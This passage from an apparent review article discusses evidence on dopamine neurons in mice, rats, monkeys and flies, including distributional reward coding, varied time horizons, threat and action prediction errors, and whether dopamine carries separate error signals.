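The average amount was 5.6 microlitres, but some neurons switched from firing below their resting rate to firing above it between the two smallest amounts, and others between the two largest. When 5 microlitres arrived, 13 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Differences between mice do not explain this, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 fired above their resting rate and 5 fired below it.

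Random variation in firing would also make the estimated reversal points differ between neurons. To check whether this explained the differences, Dabney and colleagues split each neuron's trials into random halves and estimated the reversal point in each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.58, which would almost never occur by chance.

Distributional learning also predicts that a neuron with a high reversal point should respond more steeply above that point than below it, because optimistic predictors give more weight to positive errors. Dabney and colleagues measured both slopes for each neuron and calculated τ, the upper slope divided by the sum of the two. It averaged 0.48, and neurons with a higher τ had higher reversal points, as predicted. The researchers estimated the slopes from one half of the trials and the reversal points from the other, so that the same noise could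 not affect both.

Each neuron supplied a τ and a reversal point, which together define an expectile. The researchers then used a computer to search for the set of 100 possible rewards that best fitted all the expectiles. These reproduced several peaks in the true distribution of water rewards, while a simulated population of ordinary predictors did not. The fit became much worse when the researchers distorted the τ values but not the reversal points.

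In a second experiment, with 31 neurons from five other mice, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the same amount of water. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% odour, while others responded to it more as they did to the 10% odour. Ten neurons were significantly optimistic and nine significantly pessimistic, whereas Dabney and colleagues expected about three of either kind by chance.

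The differences in optimism between neurons do not seem to come from a mouse expecting more reward on some days than others. The laboratory had recorded most of these neurons on different days, but a neuron's optimism was unrelated to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and four neurons recorded simultaneously in one mouse also differed in optimism.

Neighbours of the dopamine neurons that release the inhibitory chemical GABA also vary in how optimistic they are. Earlier work suggests that these cells supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward. In the mouse with the most such cells, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 pessimistic. This makes it more likely that the predictions themselves differ, not just how each dopamine neuron turns an error into firing.

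### The same recordings, read the other way

In 2016, Neir Eshel and colleagues in the same laboratory concluded from these recordings that dopamine neurons share one response curve, which each neuron scales up or down. The conclusions differ largely because the groups measured firing over different periods. Eshel's group used the first 600 milliseconds after the water arrived. Dabney's group left out the first 200 milliseconds because the neurons fire briefly during that time regardless of the amount of water, probably in response to the click of the water feeder.

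In their supplement, Dabney and colleagues report that a shared curve explains 80% of the variation in the longer period but only 40% in the shorter one. Leaving out the click seems reasonable, since a response that is the same for every amount gives no information about the prediction. But the case then depends on how firing divides into early and late parts.

The effect is also small on any single trial. When Dabney and colleagues let each neuron have its own asymmetry, their model's error in predicting firing on new trials fell by only 3.4%. Their simulations suggest that this improvement corresponds to a difference of roughly 50% in the decoded distribution. The evidence for the distribution's shape therefore comes from small differences in firing, averaged over many trials.

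### Eight mice and four delays

Masset and colleagues asked whether dopamine neurons also differ in how far ahead they predict reward. They trained eight mice with four odours, each signalling water after a different delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A green screen appeared 1.25 seconds before each odour, so that the neurons would respond mainly to what the odour predicted and less to its sudden arrival. The researchers identified 78 dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that responded strongly enough and gave usable fits.

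Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, and others responded a little less with each longer delay. The discount factors that fitted these responses averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Here is how a neuron one standard deviation above or below the average should value the same drop of water:

| Discount factor per second | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
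|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

An exponential curve fit the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbola did. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it used responses to unannounced water as its measure of zero delay. Masset and colleagues argue that surprise makes those responses unusually large, which makes the curve look more hyperbolic.

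They then used the inverse transform described earlier to decode the delay from the neurons' responses. They estimated the discount factors from half of the trials and decoded the other half. The decoded times matched the real delays closely, and decoding failed when they shuffled which response belonged to which neuron. A model with one discount factor for all neurons did worse at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds.

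### The same neurons in a virtual corridor

Masset and colleagues also analysed 90 dopamine neurons from 13 mice in a virtual corridor. The scene moved at a set speed whatever the mouse did, and water came after 7.35 seconds. Firing rose significantly during the approach in 53 neurons and fell significantly in 32.

Different discount factors can produce both patterns. Suppose the value grows by half every second as the water gets closer, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. For a neuron with γ = 0.9, the first error is 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 and the next is 0.9 × 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.53, so its firing rises. For a neuron with γ = 0.5, the errors are −0.25 and −0.38, so its firing falls. At γ = 0.67, growth and discounting cancel, so the firing stays flat.

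The team recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. These neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, or about 0.34 in an analysis that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. The team could also decode the delays in the odour task using the discount factors from the corridor task. This suggests that a neuron's horizon is partly a property of the neuron, although with a correlation of this size, the task may also matter a lot.

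However, the corridor experiment does not show that the neurons hold different predictions, because Masset and colleagues could fit the ramps equally well with a separate value function for each neuron or with one shared by all of them, as in the example above. They suggest that the brain may mix the two arrangements.

The odour task is better evidence on this point because the proportions among a neuron's four odour responses differed widely from neuron to neuron. If every neuron used the same value function, each odour would have the same value for all of them. A neuron's own discount factor would then scale its four responses up or down together, leaving their proportions the same in every neuron.

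### Time, size and place

A learner can know the spread of reward sizes and the spread of delays without knowing which sizes come with which delays. For example, one odour might lead to either a small drop soon or a large drop late, and another to either a large drop soon or a small drop late. Both odours have the same possible sizes and delays, and only the pairing differs.

Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, looked for a code that keeps each reward's size paired with its time. Dopamine neurons in their mice differed both in how they discounted delayed rewards and in how they responded to reward size. From 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue, the researchers decoded a joint map of when the reward would come and how large it would be.

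Horizons may also differ by region. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in the striatum of rats and found that horizons were longest in the lower part, shorter in the upper middle and shortest in the upper outer part. The circuit study described in the first section, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, found a trend in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine as rats worked for rewards, while the circuit study stimulated striatal cells in mice, so they may not have measured the same thing. Masset and colleagues found no link between a neuron's horizon and its side-to-side position, but they took few samples from the outer side.

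### Does the spread reach the striatum?

If dopamine neurons teach the striatum a whole distribution of rewards, striatal cells should respond differently to a safe reward and a risky one with the same average. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference, and the 2024 preprint gives the details.

Lowet and colleagues trained 12 mice with six odours. Two odours predicted no water, two always predicted 4 microlitres, and two predicted 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The fixed and variable odours therefore predicted the same average amount. The mice licked equally for both, and their facial movements, pupil size and running did not reliably differ between the two. So a difference in brain activity between fixed and variable odours would be unlikely to come from movement or preference.

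The researchers recorded 13,997 striatal neurons. About 73% of the variation between odours lay along one dimension, which separated rewarded from unrewarded odours. A second dimension held about 10% and separated fixed from variable odours. A program trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour from the neurons' activity could also distinguish the other pair better than chance, so the neurons were not just responding to particular smells.

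There are reasons for caution. Fewer individual neurons tracked the variance than Lowet and colleagues would have expected from odour responses alone, so the evidence comes from the pattern across the population. The variance signal was also much weaker than the signal for the average.

The preprint also tests whether the pattern depends on dopamine. In five mice, the researchers injected a toxin into the striatum on one side of the brain, killing dopamine neurons that project there. After training, the fixed and variable odours were harder to tell apart in the activity on that side, but rewarded and unrewarded odours were as distinct as on the other side. This fits the idea that the striatum uses dopamine to learn the spread of possible rewards. It is harder to reconcile with the older idea that the striatum uses dopamine to learn their average, although some dopamine neurons survived and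 the healthy side could have passed the average to the injected side.

Lowet and colleagues then propose a circuit. Most striatal cells carry one of two dopamine receptors, D1 or D2, and dopamine changes the connections of the two types in opposite directions. D1 cells learn more from positive errors and D2 cells from negative ones, so D1 cells should become optimistic and D2 cells pessimistic. D2 cells also fire less when their prediction is higher.

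For example, a predictor with τ = 0.8 would settle at 5.2 microlitres for the variable odour and one with τ = 0.2 at 2.8, while both would settle at 4 for the fixed odour. Compared with the fixed odour, the variable odour should therefore be further from "no water" in the activity of the optimistic cells and closer to it in the activity of the pessimistic ones. Imaging of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons, from four mice each, found this pattern. A single average predictor would put both odours at the same distance from "no water". The data did not distinguish an expectile version of the circuit from a nearly identical quantile version.

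*Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that the dopamine neurons with the clearest prediction errors project either broadly across the striatum or to the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens, where Lowet and colleagues found the strongest variance signal. These neurons differed from one another roughly as a quantile code would require. Other dopamine neurons did not carry a pure prediction error, so perhaps only some dopamine neurons use a distributional code.

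### Could one prediction explain the variety?

The supplement by Dabney and colleagues tests several models in which all the neurons share one prediction and only appear to differ. The models differ in what they expect from the recordings:

| Model with one prediction | What it expects | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the error | Reversal points from the two halves of the trials are unrelated | They agree |
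| Constant extra firing in each neuron | Differences vanish once resting firing is subtracted | Differences remain |
| Constant extra firing, with a limit on how far firing can rise or fall | Neurons with higher reversal points have a lower τ | They have a higher τ |
| Extra firing only when the reward arrives | Reversal points and τ are unrelated | They rise together |
| Different slopes in each neuron, but errors pooled to teach one prediction | Reversal points and τ are unrelated | They rise together |

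The third model surprised Dabney and colleagues. All its simulated neurons had the same reversal point, but their estimated reversal points looked reliably different because noise near the limit of a neuron's firing shifted the estimates in a consistent direction. Reliable differences in reversal points are therefore not enough to establish that neurons hold different predictions, and the argument has to depend mostly on the link between reversal points and τ.

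That link could be an artefact of fitting straight lines to responses that flatten off for large errors. A neuron with a high reversal point meets only small positive errors, where its curve is steep, so it would seem to have a high τ even if its underlying curve were the same as other neurons'. Dabney and colleagues refitted the data with a curve that flattens strongly, and the correlation was still 0.41. Straight lines also described most neurons well, since a curve was a better choice in only 6 of 79 fits.

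Two other models in the supplement are themselves forms of distributional learning. In one, every neuron responds with equal slopes and the asymmetry arises at the connections that dopamine changes, as it partly does in Lowet and colleagues' circuit. This model would give different reversal points without the link to τ, so it cannot describe the only mechanism, but that mechanism could operate alongside asymmetric firing. In the other, each dopamine neuron has to send its error mainly to the predictors that supply its own prediction. Simulations still worked when this wiring was fairly imprecise, but if every error reached every predictor equally, the system would become ordinary temporal-difference learning. Tracing these loops in a real brain would therefore test the theory directly.

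### Where the asymmetry might come from

Dopamine responses also adjust to the range of rewards on offer. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes an experiment in which each picture predicted one of two amounts with equal chance. The larger amount in each pair produced the same burst, even when the larger amounts of different pairs differed tenfold. So dopamine activity can depend on the spread of rewards even if every neuron predicts the same average. Dabney and colleagues built this scaling into most of their rival models and found that it doesn't spread out the reversal points, because every neuron still learns to predict the average.

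*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* gives scaling a larger role. In its model, neurons compute errors from normalized rewards, which makes them respond unequally to gains and losses. If the normalization settings differ between neurons, the neurons can show the kinds of variety that Dabney and colleagues reported. The model offers a mechanism for a distributional code, but it also raises the possibility that the code is a by-product of scaling.

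One way to find out would be to record the same neurons while the range of rewards changes. If a neuron's asymmetry comes from where the rewards fall on its response curve, its τ should change with the range. Dabney and colleagues predict that neurons will keep their order from pessimistic to optimistic even though their reversal points move. This prediction has partial support outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* examined neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that helps evaluate choices. Neurons that were optimistic with one set of cues tended to be optimistic with another, with a correlation of 0.41. Because both sets predicted the same values, this result rules out a preference for particular pictures as the explanation but doesn't test a new range of rewards.

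Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that, on some later accounts of the dopamine data, the brain may not have a probabilistic code for value. A population of neurons can cover a range of rewards without representing their probabilities. If each neuron responds best to changes within a narrow band of rewards, neurons with different bands can together signal any reward more precisely than identical neurons could, much as cells in the eye divide up the range of brightness. Their reversal points would then vary only because this makes the signal more accurate. It would be hard to distinguish this from distributional learning just by recording the variety. A more informative experiment would be to stimulate only the optimistic neurons during learning and see whether the striatum comes to predict a different spread of rewards.

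### Values that fade

The evidence for different horizons has a rival of its own. In Kato and Morita's value-decay model (2025), learned values fade unless experience renews them. A simple version shows why this matters for Masset and colleagues' result. On each visit, learning adds αδ to a value and fading removes a fraction φ of it. The value stops changing when the two are equal, which happens when

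V(s) = V(s′) × γ/(1 + φ/α)

With a discount factor γ = 0.9, a learning rate α = 0.1 and no fading, each state's value is 0.9 times that of the next state. This ratio falls to 0.82 if values fade by 1% per visit, and to 0.75 if they fade by 2%. Two neurons with the same discount factor would therefore seem to have different horizons if their predictors' values faded at different rates.

The response to the water itself could distinguish the two explanations. With discounting alone, a fully predicted drop worth 1 produces no error, but with 2% fading the prediction settles at 0.83, so each drop still produces an error of 0.17. If values fade, neurons with shorter apparent horizons should respond more to water that the mouse fully expects, provided their learning rates are similar. Longer breaks between trials should also shorten the apparent horizons if the fading happens over time, but they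 would not change a fixed discount factor.

### Is it a prediction error at all?

All of these interpretations assume that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. If they don't, a neuron's reversal point is just the amount of water that leaves its firing unchanged, and there is no reason to treat it as a prediction.

The main rival model discussed in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) is ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed it, thinks dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one.

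Mesa reports new evidence for prediction errors from the Uchida laboratory circuit study that also estimated discount factors by region. Stimulating D1 cells in the nucleus accumbens made dopamine neurons fire a burst, then inhibited them after a delay. The dopamine neurons thus receive the current value minus a slightly earlier one, which is close to the γV(s′) − V(s) in the temporal-difference formula. The relative sizes of the burst and the inhibition could set the discount factor. The response also appeared in untrained mice, so the circuit seems to be built in.

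Namboodiri replies that the subtraction circuit does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because his model also takes a difference between the current state and the previous one. Mesa also quotes Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved, as saying the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed what mice choose. Uchida himself says temporal-difference errors are only part of how animals learn from rewards.

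Dabney and colleagues' recordings could help here. A model with one causal strength for each pair of events doesn't obviously predict that some neurons would pause and others burst at the same 5 microlitres, or that the reversal points would rise with τ. ANCCR could account for this if the strengths varied between neurons, but it would then need to explain why they vary in this way. Repeating the experiment with the same amounts of water but a different causal link between cue and water would be a better test, since only ANCCR ties the response to causation itself.

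### Decodable is not the same as used

Decoding a distribution of rewards from dopamine neurons shows that the information is there, but the mouse's brain may have no circuit that extracts it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, though the hand does not use that information. In their main analysis, Dabney and colleagues also restricted the decoder to rewards within the range that the mice received, although it gave a similar, noisier result without that limit.

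The behavioural evidence is mixed. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discounting they measured in neurons and what they inferred from licking. Sousa and colleagues found that the reward times they decoded from dopamine neurons correlated with when mice began to act in anticipation, which suggests that something in the brain uses similar information. But a correlation would also appear if the neurons and the behaviour both depended on a clock elsewhere in the brain.

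Interventions are stronger evidence. Lowet and colleagues used light to excite or inhibit D1 or D2 cells in 25 mice while the mice waited for water. Their circuit model matched the changes in licking better than the other codes they tried. But the model predicts licking from the average of all its optimistic and pessimistic predictors, so the experiment supports the division of labour between D1 and D2 cells but does not show that mice use the spread of predictions. In the main experiment, the mice licked as much for the variable odour as for the fixed one.

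The spread could still be useful for learning, as it was in the simulated network that learned to tell dogs from birds. On the side of the brain with the dopamine lesion, Lowet and colleagues found it harder to identify from striatal activity which odour a mouse had smelled, mostly because the fixed and variable odours became easier to confuse. Learning the distribution may help the brain separate the odours, which would explain this result, but the result could also be a more general effect of losing dopamine.

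Dabney and colleagues proposed a more decisive experiment, in which researchers would use light to activate only the optimistic or only the pessimistic dopamine neurons while an animal learned about a cue. If the animal uses the distribution, the activation should change its later behaviour in ways that depend on the spread of rewards and not only on their average. Picking out the right neurons is difficult because the optimistic and pessimistic ones lay side by side in the same mice and all responded to the same blue light.

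## Do dopamine neurons report different kinds of event?

The neurons in the previous section could all have been predicting the same water reward. A neuron that reported threats, or the relief of thirst, would be harder to explain with a single reward signal. Fruit flies have the clearest arrangement for reporting different kinds of event separately, in the compartments of the mushroom body.

### Compartments in the fly

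Kenyon cells carry odour information to output neurons, which push the fly towards particular actions. Each compartment contains the input branches of certain output neurons and has its own class of dopamine neurons. The connections carrying an odour's signal in a compartment weaken if the odour comes just before dopamine and strengthen if the dopamine comes first.

Suppose a fly smells an odour and then finds sugar. Dopamine neurons that respond to good outcomes tend to serve compartments whose output neurons promote avoidance. The connections from the neurons that respond to the odour to those output neurons weaken, so the fly is more likely to approach the odour next time.

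The fly's dopamine neurons respond to more than reward and punishment. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, list novelty, expected reward and movement among the other influences on these neurons. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* notes that particular subsets take part in behaviour driven by thirst or hunger.

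Jiang and Litwin-Kumar asked how a fly could learn anything useful from such a mixture. They simulated 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 neurons that carry feedback among them, with 200 Kenyon cells supplying the odour signals. To stand in for evolution and development, they first adjusted the connections among the 100 neurons until the network correctly classified odours as good or bad. They then fixed those connections and let the network learn about new odours using only the dopamine rule. They never specified what the dopamine neurons should signal.

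The dopamine neurons came to respond to different events, with one broad group responding to rewards and another to punishments. Some paused when an expected reward failed to come, as in the classic theory. Others fired for one kind of outcome and also when the opposite kind failed to come. The classic prediction error still appeared in the population as a whole. The pattern of joint activity that explained most of the variation followed reward and predicted reward, and it quickly changed sign when a predicted reward was missing.

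The network's dopamine neurons became diverse even though it had to output only one number for each odour, so diversity alone doesn't show that an animal has many rewards. Their signals did depend on the task. When the researchers also trained the network to identify whether an odour was new, novelty became the dominant pattern in those signals. Networks with fewer compartments made more errors, but this may only be because larger networks are easier to train.

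### Threat in the tail of the striatum

Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, became more active when a threat appeared. If the axons signaled a threat simply as a negative reward, their activity should have fallen. They were also more active when a stimulus was newer or more intense, and their activity did not encode the value of rewards.

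The researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, which specifically reduced the animals' avoidance of new or intense stimuli. They also used light to activate these neurons' axons during a choice task, and the animals avoided the option that triggered the stimulation. In other parts of the dopamine system, animals repeat actions that lead to stimulation. Activating the axons in the tail also partly restored avoidance of an object that had become familiar. Menegas and colleagues conclude that dopamine supports at least two kinds of learning in the striatum, one about value and one about external threat.

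Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, studied mice that had to pursue rewards near a threatening moving object. The mice failed to get the rewards at first but gradually improved. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum promoted avoidance of the object even when the mice missed rewards as a result.

A signal that teaches an animal what to fear should also shrink as the threat becomes predictable. A conference abstract by Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reports that tail-projecting neurons carry such a prediction error during fear learning, and that animals need these neurons specifically while they acquire the fear.

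New and intense stimuli also grab attention, whether or not they are dangerous. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* raises this problem for the ventral nucleus accumbens, where dopamine axons respond to both unpleasant events and rewards, so they probably signal importance rather than harm. The tail of the striatum is a better candidate for a threat signal because its dopamine axons don't track reward value and because activating them causes avoidance. Matias reports that unpleasant air puffs also activate dopamine axons in the dorsomedial (upper middle) striatum and cause a brief two-phase response in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum, while reward errors appear throughout the striatum.

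### Learning to repeat an action

The tail may also carry an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was already inclined to take it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* found that dopamine activity in the tail encoded this error during movement in mice that had to choose an action according to a sound.

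In a simple version, a mouse's tendency to turn left after a certain tone is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it turns left, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tendency rises to 0.28, and after another left turn to 0.352. The calculation does not include reward, so wrong turns are reinforced as much as right ones. The study found, in models and experiments, that action errors alone could not support reward-guided learning. Together with reward errors, they made sound–action associations more stable, since a mouse that already chooses well mostly repeats good choices. Manipulating the signal confirmed that it reinforces repeated associations.

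An action error is therefore a second teaching signal but not a second reward, because it doesn't indicate whether an outcome is good or bad. It is less clear how this signal relates to the threat signal in the same part of the striatum. The two signals might come from different neurons, or the same neurons might respond differently in the two kinds of task.

### Fluid, flavour and neutral cues

Bodily needs, like threats, may be evaluated separately. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* found that dehydration inhibits many dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area and that rehydration activates them. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus pass on information about hydration, and thirst neurons in the brain's subfornical organ control how strongly dopamine neurons respond to it. This control resembles the need weights in Reward Bases.

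The study also separated a drink's effects in the mouth from its effects in the body. Rehydration after swallowing was enough to teach animals, and this learning required dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. A reward based only on taste would therefore omit the effect of rehydration. Food and fluid also triggered dopamine release at different sites as they passed through successive stages of ingestion, which would not happen with a single broadcast signal. But the brain could still add taste and rehydration together when it chooses what to drink.

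Some dopamine neurons respond when a reward changes but its value stays the same. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, gave rats either a different number of drops or a different flavour than they expected. Dopamine neurons fired more after extra drops and after a change of flavour. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in rats during sensory preconditioning. In both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, the release tracked errors in predicting the neutral stimuli and, later, errors in predicting reward.

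These results expand the kinds of prediction that dopamine can help the brain learn, but they don't show that each kind has its own neurons. If the same burst can signal either an extra drop or a new flavour, a striatal cell needs other information to distinguish between the two errors.

### Fifty-two labelled neurons

Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, looked for separate messages from dopamine neurons in a simple task. Mice heard a one-second tone that signalled a reward two seconds after the tone began. The researchers recorded single neurons, then labelled each one to confirm that it was a dopamine neuron and find its exact position.

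Of the 52 neurons, 16 encoded the reward, 9 the tone, 17 licking and 8 other movements. Thirteen encoded more than one of these, and 20 encoded none. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra behaved almost identically as groups, and position within the midbrain explained little.

The probable destination of a neuron's axon explained more. The researchers injected a tracer into four parts of the striatum to learn where the neurons projecting to each part lie and which proteins they contain. They then used each recorded neuron's position and proteins to infer where it projected. The ten neurons that probably projected to the dorsomedial striatum did not fire more when the fully expected reward arrived. Those that probably projected to the outer striatum did, although a fully expected reward should produce no classic prediction error. Recordings from dopamine axons in four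 mice showed a similar division.

The study doesn't establish what the outer neurons signal. Avvisati and colleagues suggest that these neurons underestimate the reward, which would make them another group with different predictions of the same reward. A neuron that responds during licking might also be responding to the tongue's movement, its contact with the spout or the reward. The groups were small and overlapped, and the researchers did not manipulate the neurons.

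### One reward, many inputs

Many of these responses might come from neurons that all learn about one reward. In the feature-specific model, each dopamine neuron computes an error from a subset of what the animal knows about its situation. If φᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is the amount of reward that the animal has learned to predict from it, and N is the number of features, neuron i signals

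δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

where φᵢ′ is the feature's strength one step later. The errors add up to the ordinary prediction error.

Suppose a mouse in a corridor uses two features, being near the end (w = 0.5) and a tower on the left (w = 0.3). Each is either present or absent, and there is no discounting.

| Event | Position neuron | Tower neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse nears the end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
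| A left tower appears | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A reward of 1 arrives and both features vanish | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No reward arrives and both features vanish | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

One neuron seems to respond to place and the other to vision, but both learn about the same reward, which adds 0.5 to each when it arrives. The model therefore predicts varied responses before an outcome and similar responses to the reward. The group that proposed the model had found this pattern in mice that ran through a virtual maze, saw towers on both sides and earned a reward for turning towards the side with more. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* also contrasts the variety in how dopamine relates to behaviour with the reward error, which differs between neurons only in one scalar parameter. Schultz makes a similar case for a common scale.

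The group reanalysed its recordings and found that dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to towers on the side that was already ahead. Neurons that signal a reward error should respond this way, because another tower on the leading side makes a correct choice more likely, while a tower that narrows the lead makes the answer less certain. A neuron that merely detected left towers should respond equally to all of them.

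Before the mouse has learned anything, a feature with w = 0 should produce no response. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) showed mice striped patterns on the left or right of a screen, without rewards. Dopamine axons in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to patterns on the side opposite the recording. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about that side, and stimulating the axons when a pattern appeared there improved performance.

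Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that different parts of the striatum start out ready to learn about different features, which would narrow an animal's search for what predicts reward. In the model, some weights would then begin above zero. The responses might also be a bonus from the superior colliculus for conspicuous stimuli, independent of predicted reward.

The brain could also compute a general error first and attach a feature to it afterwards. Oemisch, Westendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, recorded 1,960 units in the cortex and striatum of two monkeys. Colour, not location or motion, determined which choice earned juice. About 53% of the neurons they analysed signalled errors that depended on a feature of the choice, such as its colour. These signals arose later than general reward errors.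 A quarter of the general signals had appeared by 255 milliseconds after feedback, and a quarter of the feature-specific ones by 355 milliseconds. These were not dopamine neurons, so the result doesn't show whether dopamine carries information about features.

### Mice that used half the evidence

Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, provide the best test of whether such partial errors affect learning separately. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel towards a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen, with water as the reward. Thirty reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days. Some learned about both sides. Others learned about only one, for example turning one way when the pattern was on the right and the other way when it wasn't. Both strategies worked equally well.

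In the one-sided mice, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose at patterns on the side they used and hardly at all at patterns on the other side, even when the researchers matched accuracy for the two sides. Suppose a mouse is right 90% of the time on each side. If the neurons use everything the mouse knows, the error is 0.1 when water arrives on either side. If they use only the right-hand pattern, the error is still 0.1 after that pattern but 1 after the left-hand one. The recordings matched the second case, with large responses to water after patterns that the mice did not use.

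Liebana and colleagues then inhibited dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum of five mice at random moments throughout training. The mice's accuracy stayed near 50%, but they still reacted faster with practice and developed a preference for one side, so the inhibition mainly prevented them from learning to use the patterns.

In five other mice that had learned the one-sided strategy, the researchers stimulated dopamine after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate only when the pattern was on the side they used. When the researchers gave water instead, the mice changed their behaviour on all kinds of trial, most of all when the pattern was on the side they ignored. Extra dopamine in this region therefore did not have the same effect as extra reward.

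Liebana and colleagues compared networks that learned from one total error with networks that learned from a total error in their first layer and partial errors in the next. Both reproduced the mice's learning histories, but only those with partial errors reproduced the difference between dopamine and water. The feature-specific model adds the partial errors back together before they train the striatum. Liebana and colleagues' results count against that step, at least in the dorsolateral striatum, though five mice per manipulation is a small sample. All the errors in their model still concern one reward, water.

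### Telling many rewards from many inputs

The two accounts make different predictions if researchers change the outcome and not just the cues.

| Experiment | Many rewards | One reward, many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver unexpected food, water and threats | Different neurons respond to each | All neurons respond to each outcome according to its overall value |
| Stop a cue from predicting reward | A neuron keeps responding if the cue still predicts its own signal | Responses to the cue fade |
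| Stimulate one group of neurons after an action | The effect can be avoidance, or can depend on a particular need | The animal repeats the action, perhaps only for certain cues |

Dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum come closest to meeting the first and third tests for many rewards. They respond to threats but do not encode reward value, and stimulating them causes avoidance. The monkey neurons that responded differently to juice and banana are weaker evidence on the first test. Responses to place, towers, licking and movement are inconclusive, because any of these could help predict a single reward.

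The evidence on fluid is intermediate. Rehydration can teach an animal even when it doesn't taste the water, but the rehydration signal could be one of several contributions to a common total. A stronger test would be to stimulate the dopamine neurons that respond to fluid while the animal is in a particular place, then check whether it seeks out that place only when thirsty. If it went there just as eagerly when hungry, the stimulation would have taught it something about general value.

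### Can dopamine deliver separate messages?

Even if dopamine neurons compute different errors, their targets may not receive them separately. A single neuron in the substantia nigra can send branches through up to 5% of the striatum, and dopamine diffuses through the space between cells after release, so signals from different neurons mix. This mixing suits the feature-specific model, because thorough mixing restores the ordinary error, but it is a problem for models that need the errors to stay separate, except where the errors go to different regions, as in the tail of the striatum or the compartments of the fly brain.

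*Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2023) showed in a simulation that dopamine can still carry separate error signals when they partly mix. Suppose a reaching paw has a horizontal error of +1 and a vertical error of −1. Striatal cell A is located where it receives 0.8 of the horizontal signal and 0.3 of the vertical one, so its dopamine signal is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Cell B receives 0.2 and 0.7, which gives −0.5. If each cell received equal shares of the two signals, the errors would cancel and neither cell would learn.

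The cells can use these mixtures if the connections from the striatum to the next stage also learn. Those connections gradually come to match the dopamine mixtures, an effect called feedback alignment. Cell A then influences left–right movement with a strength of 0.8 and vertical movement with a strength of 0.3. Its dopamine signal of 0.5 now reflects how a change in its activity would affect the total error, so the cell can use the signal to adjust.

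In the simulation, a network had to produce a four-dimensional pattern lasting 200 milliseconds. Four dopamine neurons each carried the error in one dimension and released dopamine from ten random sites. After 5,000 trials, the network was more accurate than one in which every striatal cell received the same dopamine signal. The network with the uniform signal did no better than one whose striatal connections could not learn. The advantage depended on how far dopamine spread, because most cells received none if it barely spread and all cells received the same sum if it spread everywhere.

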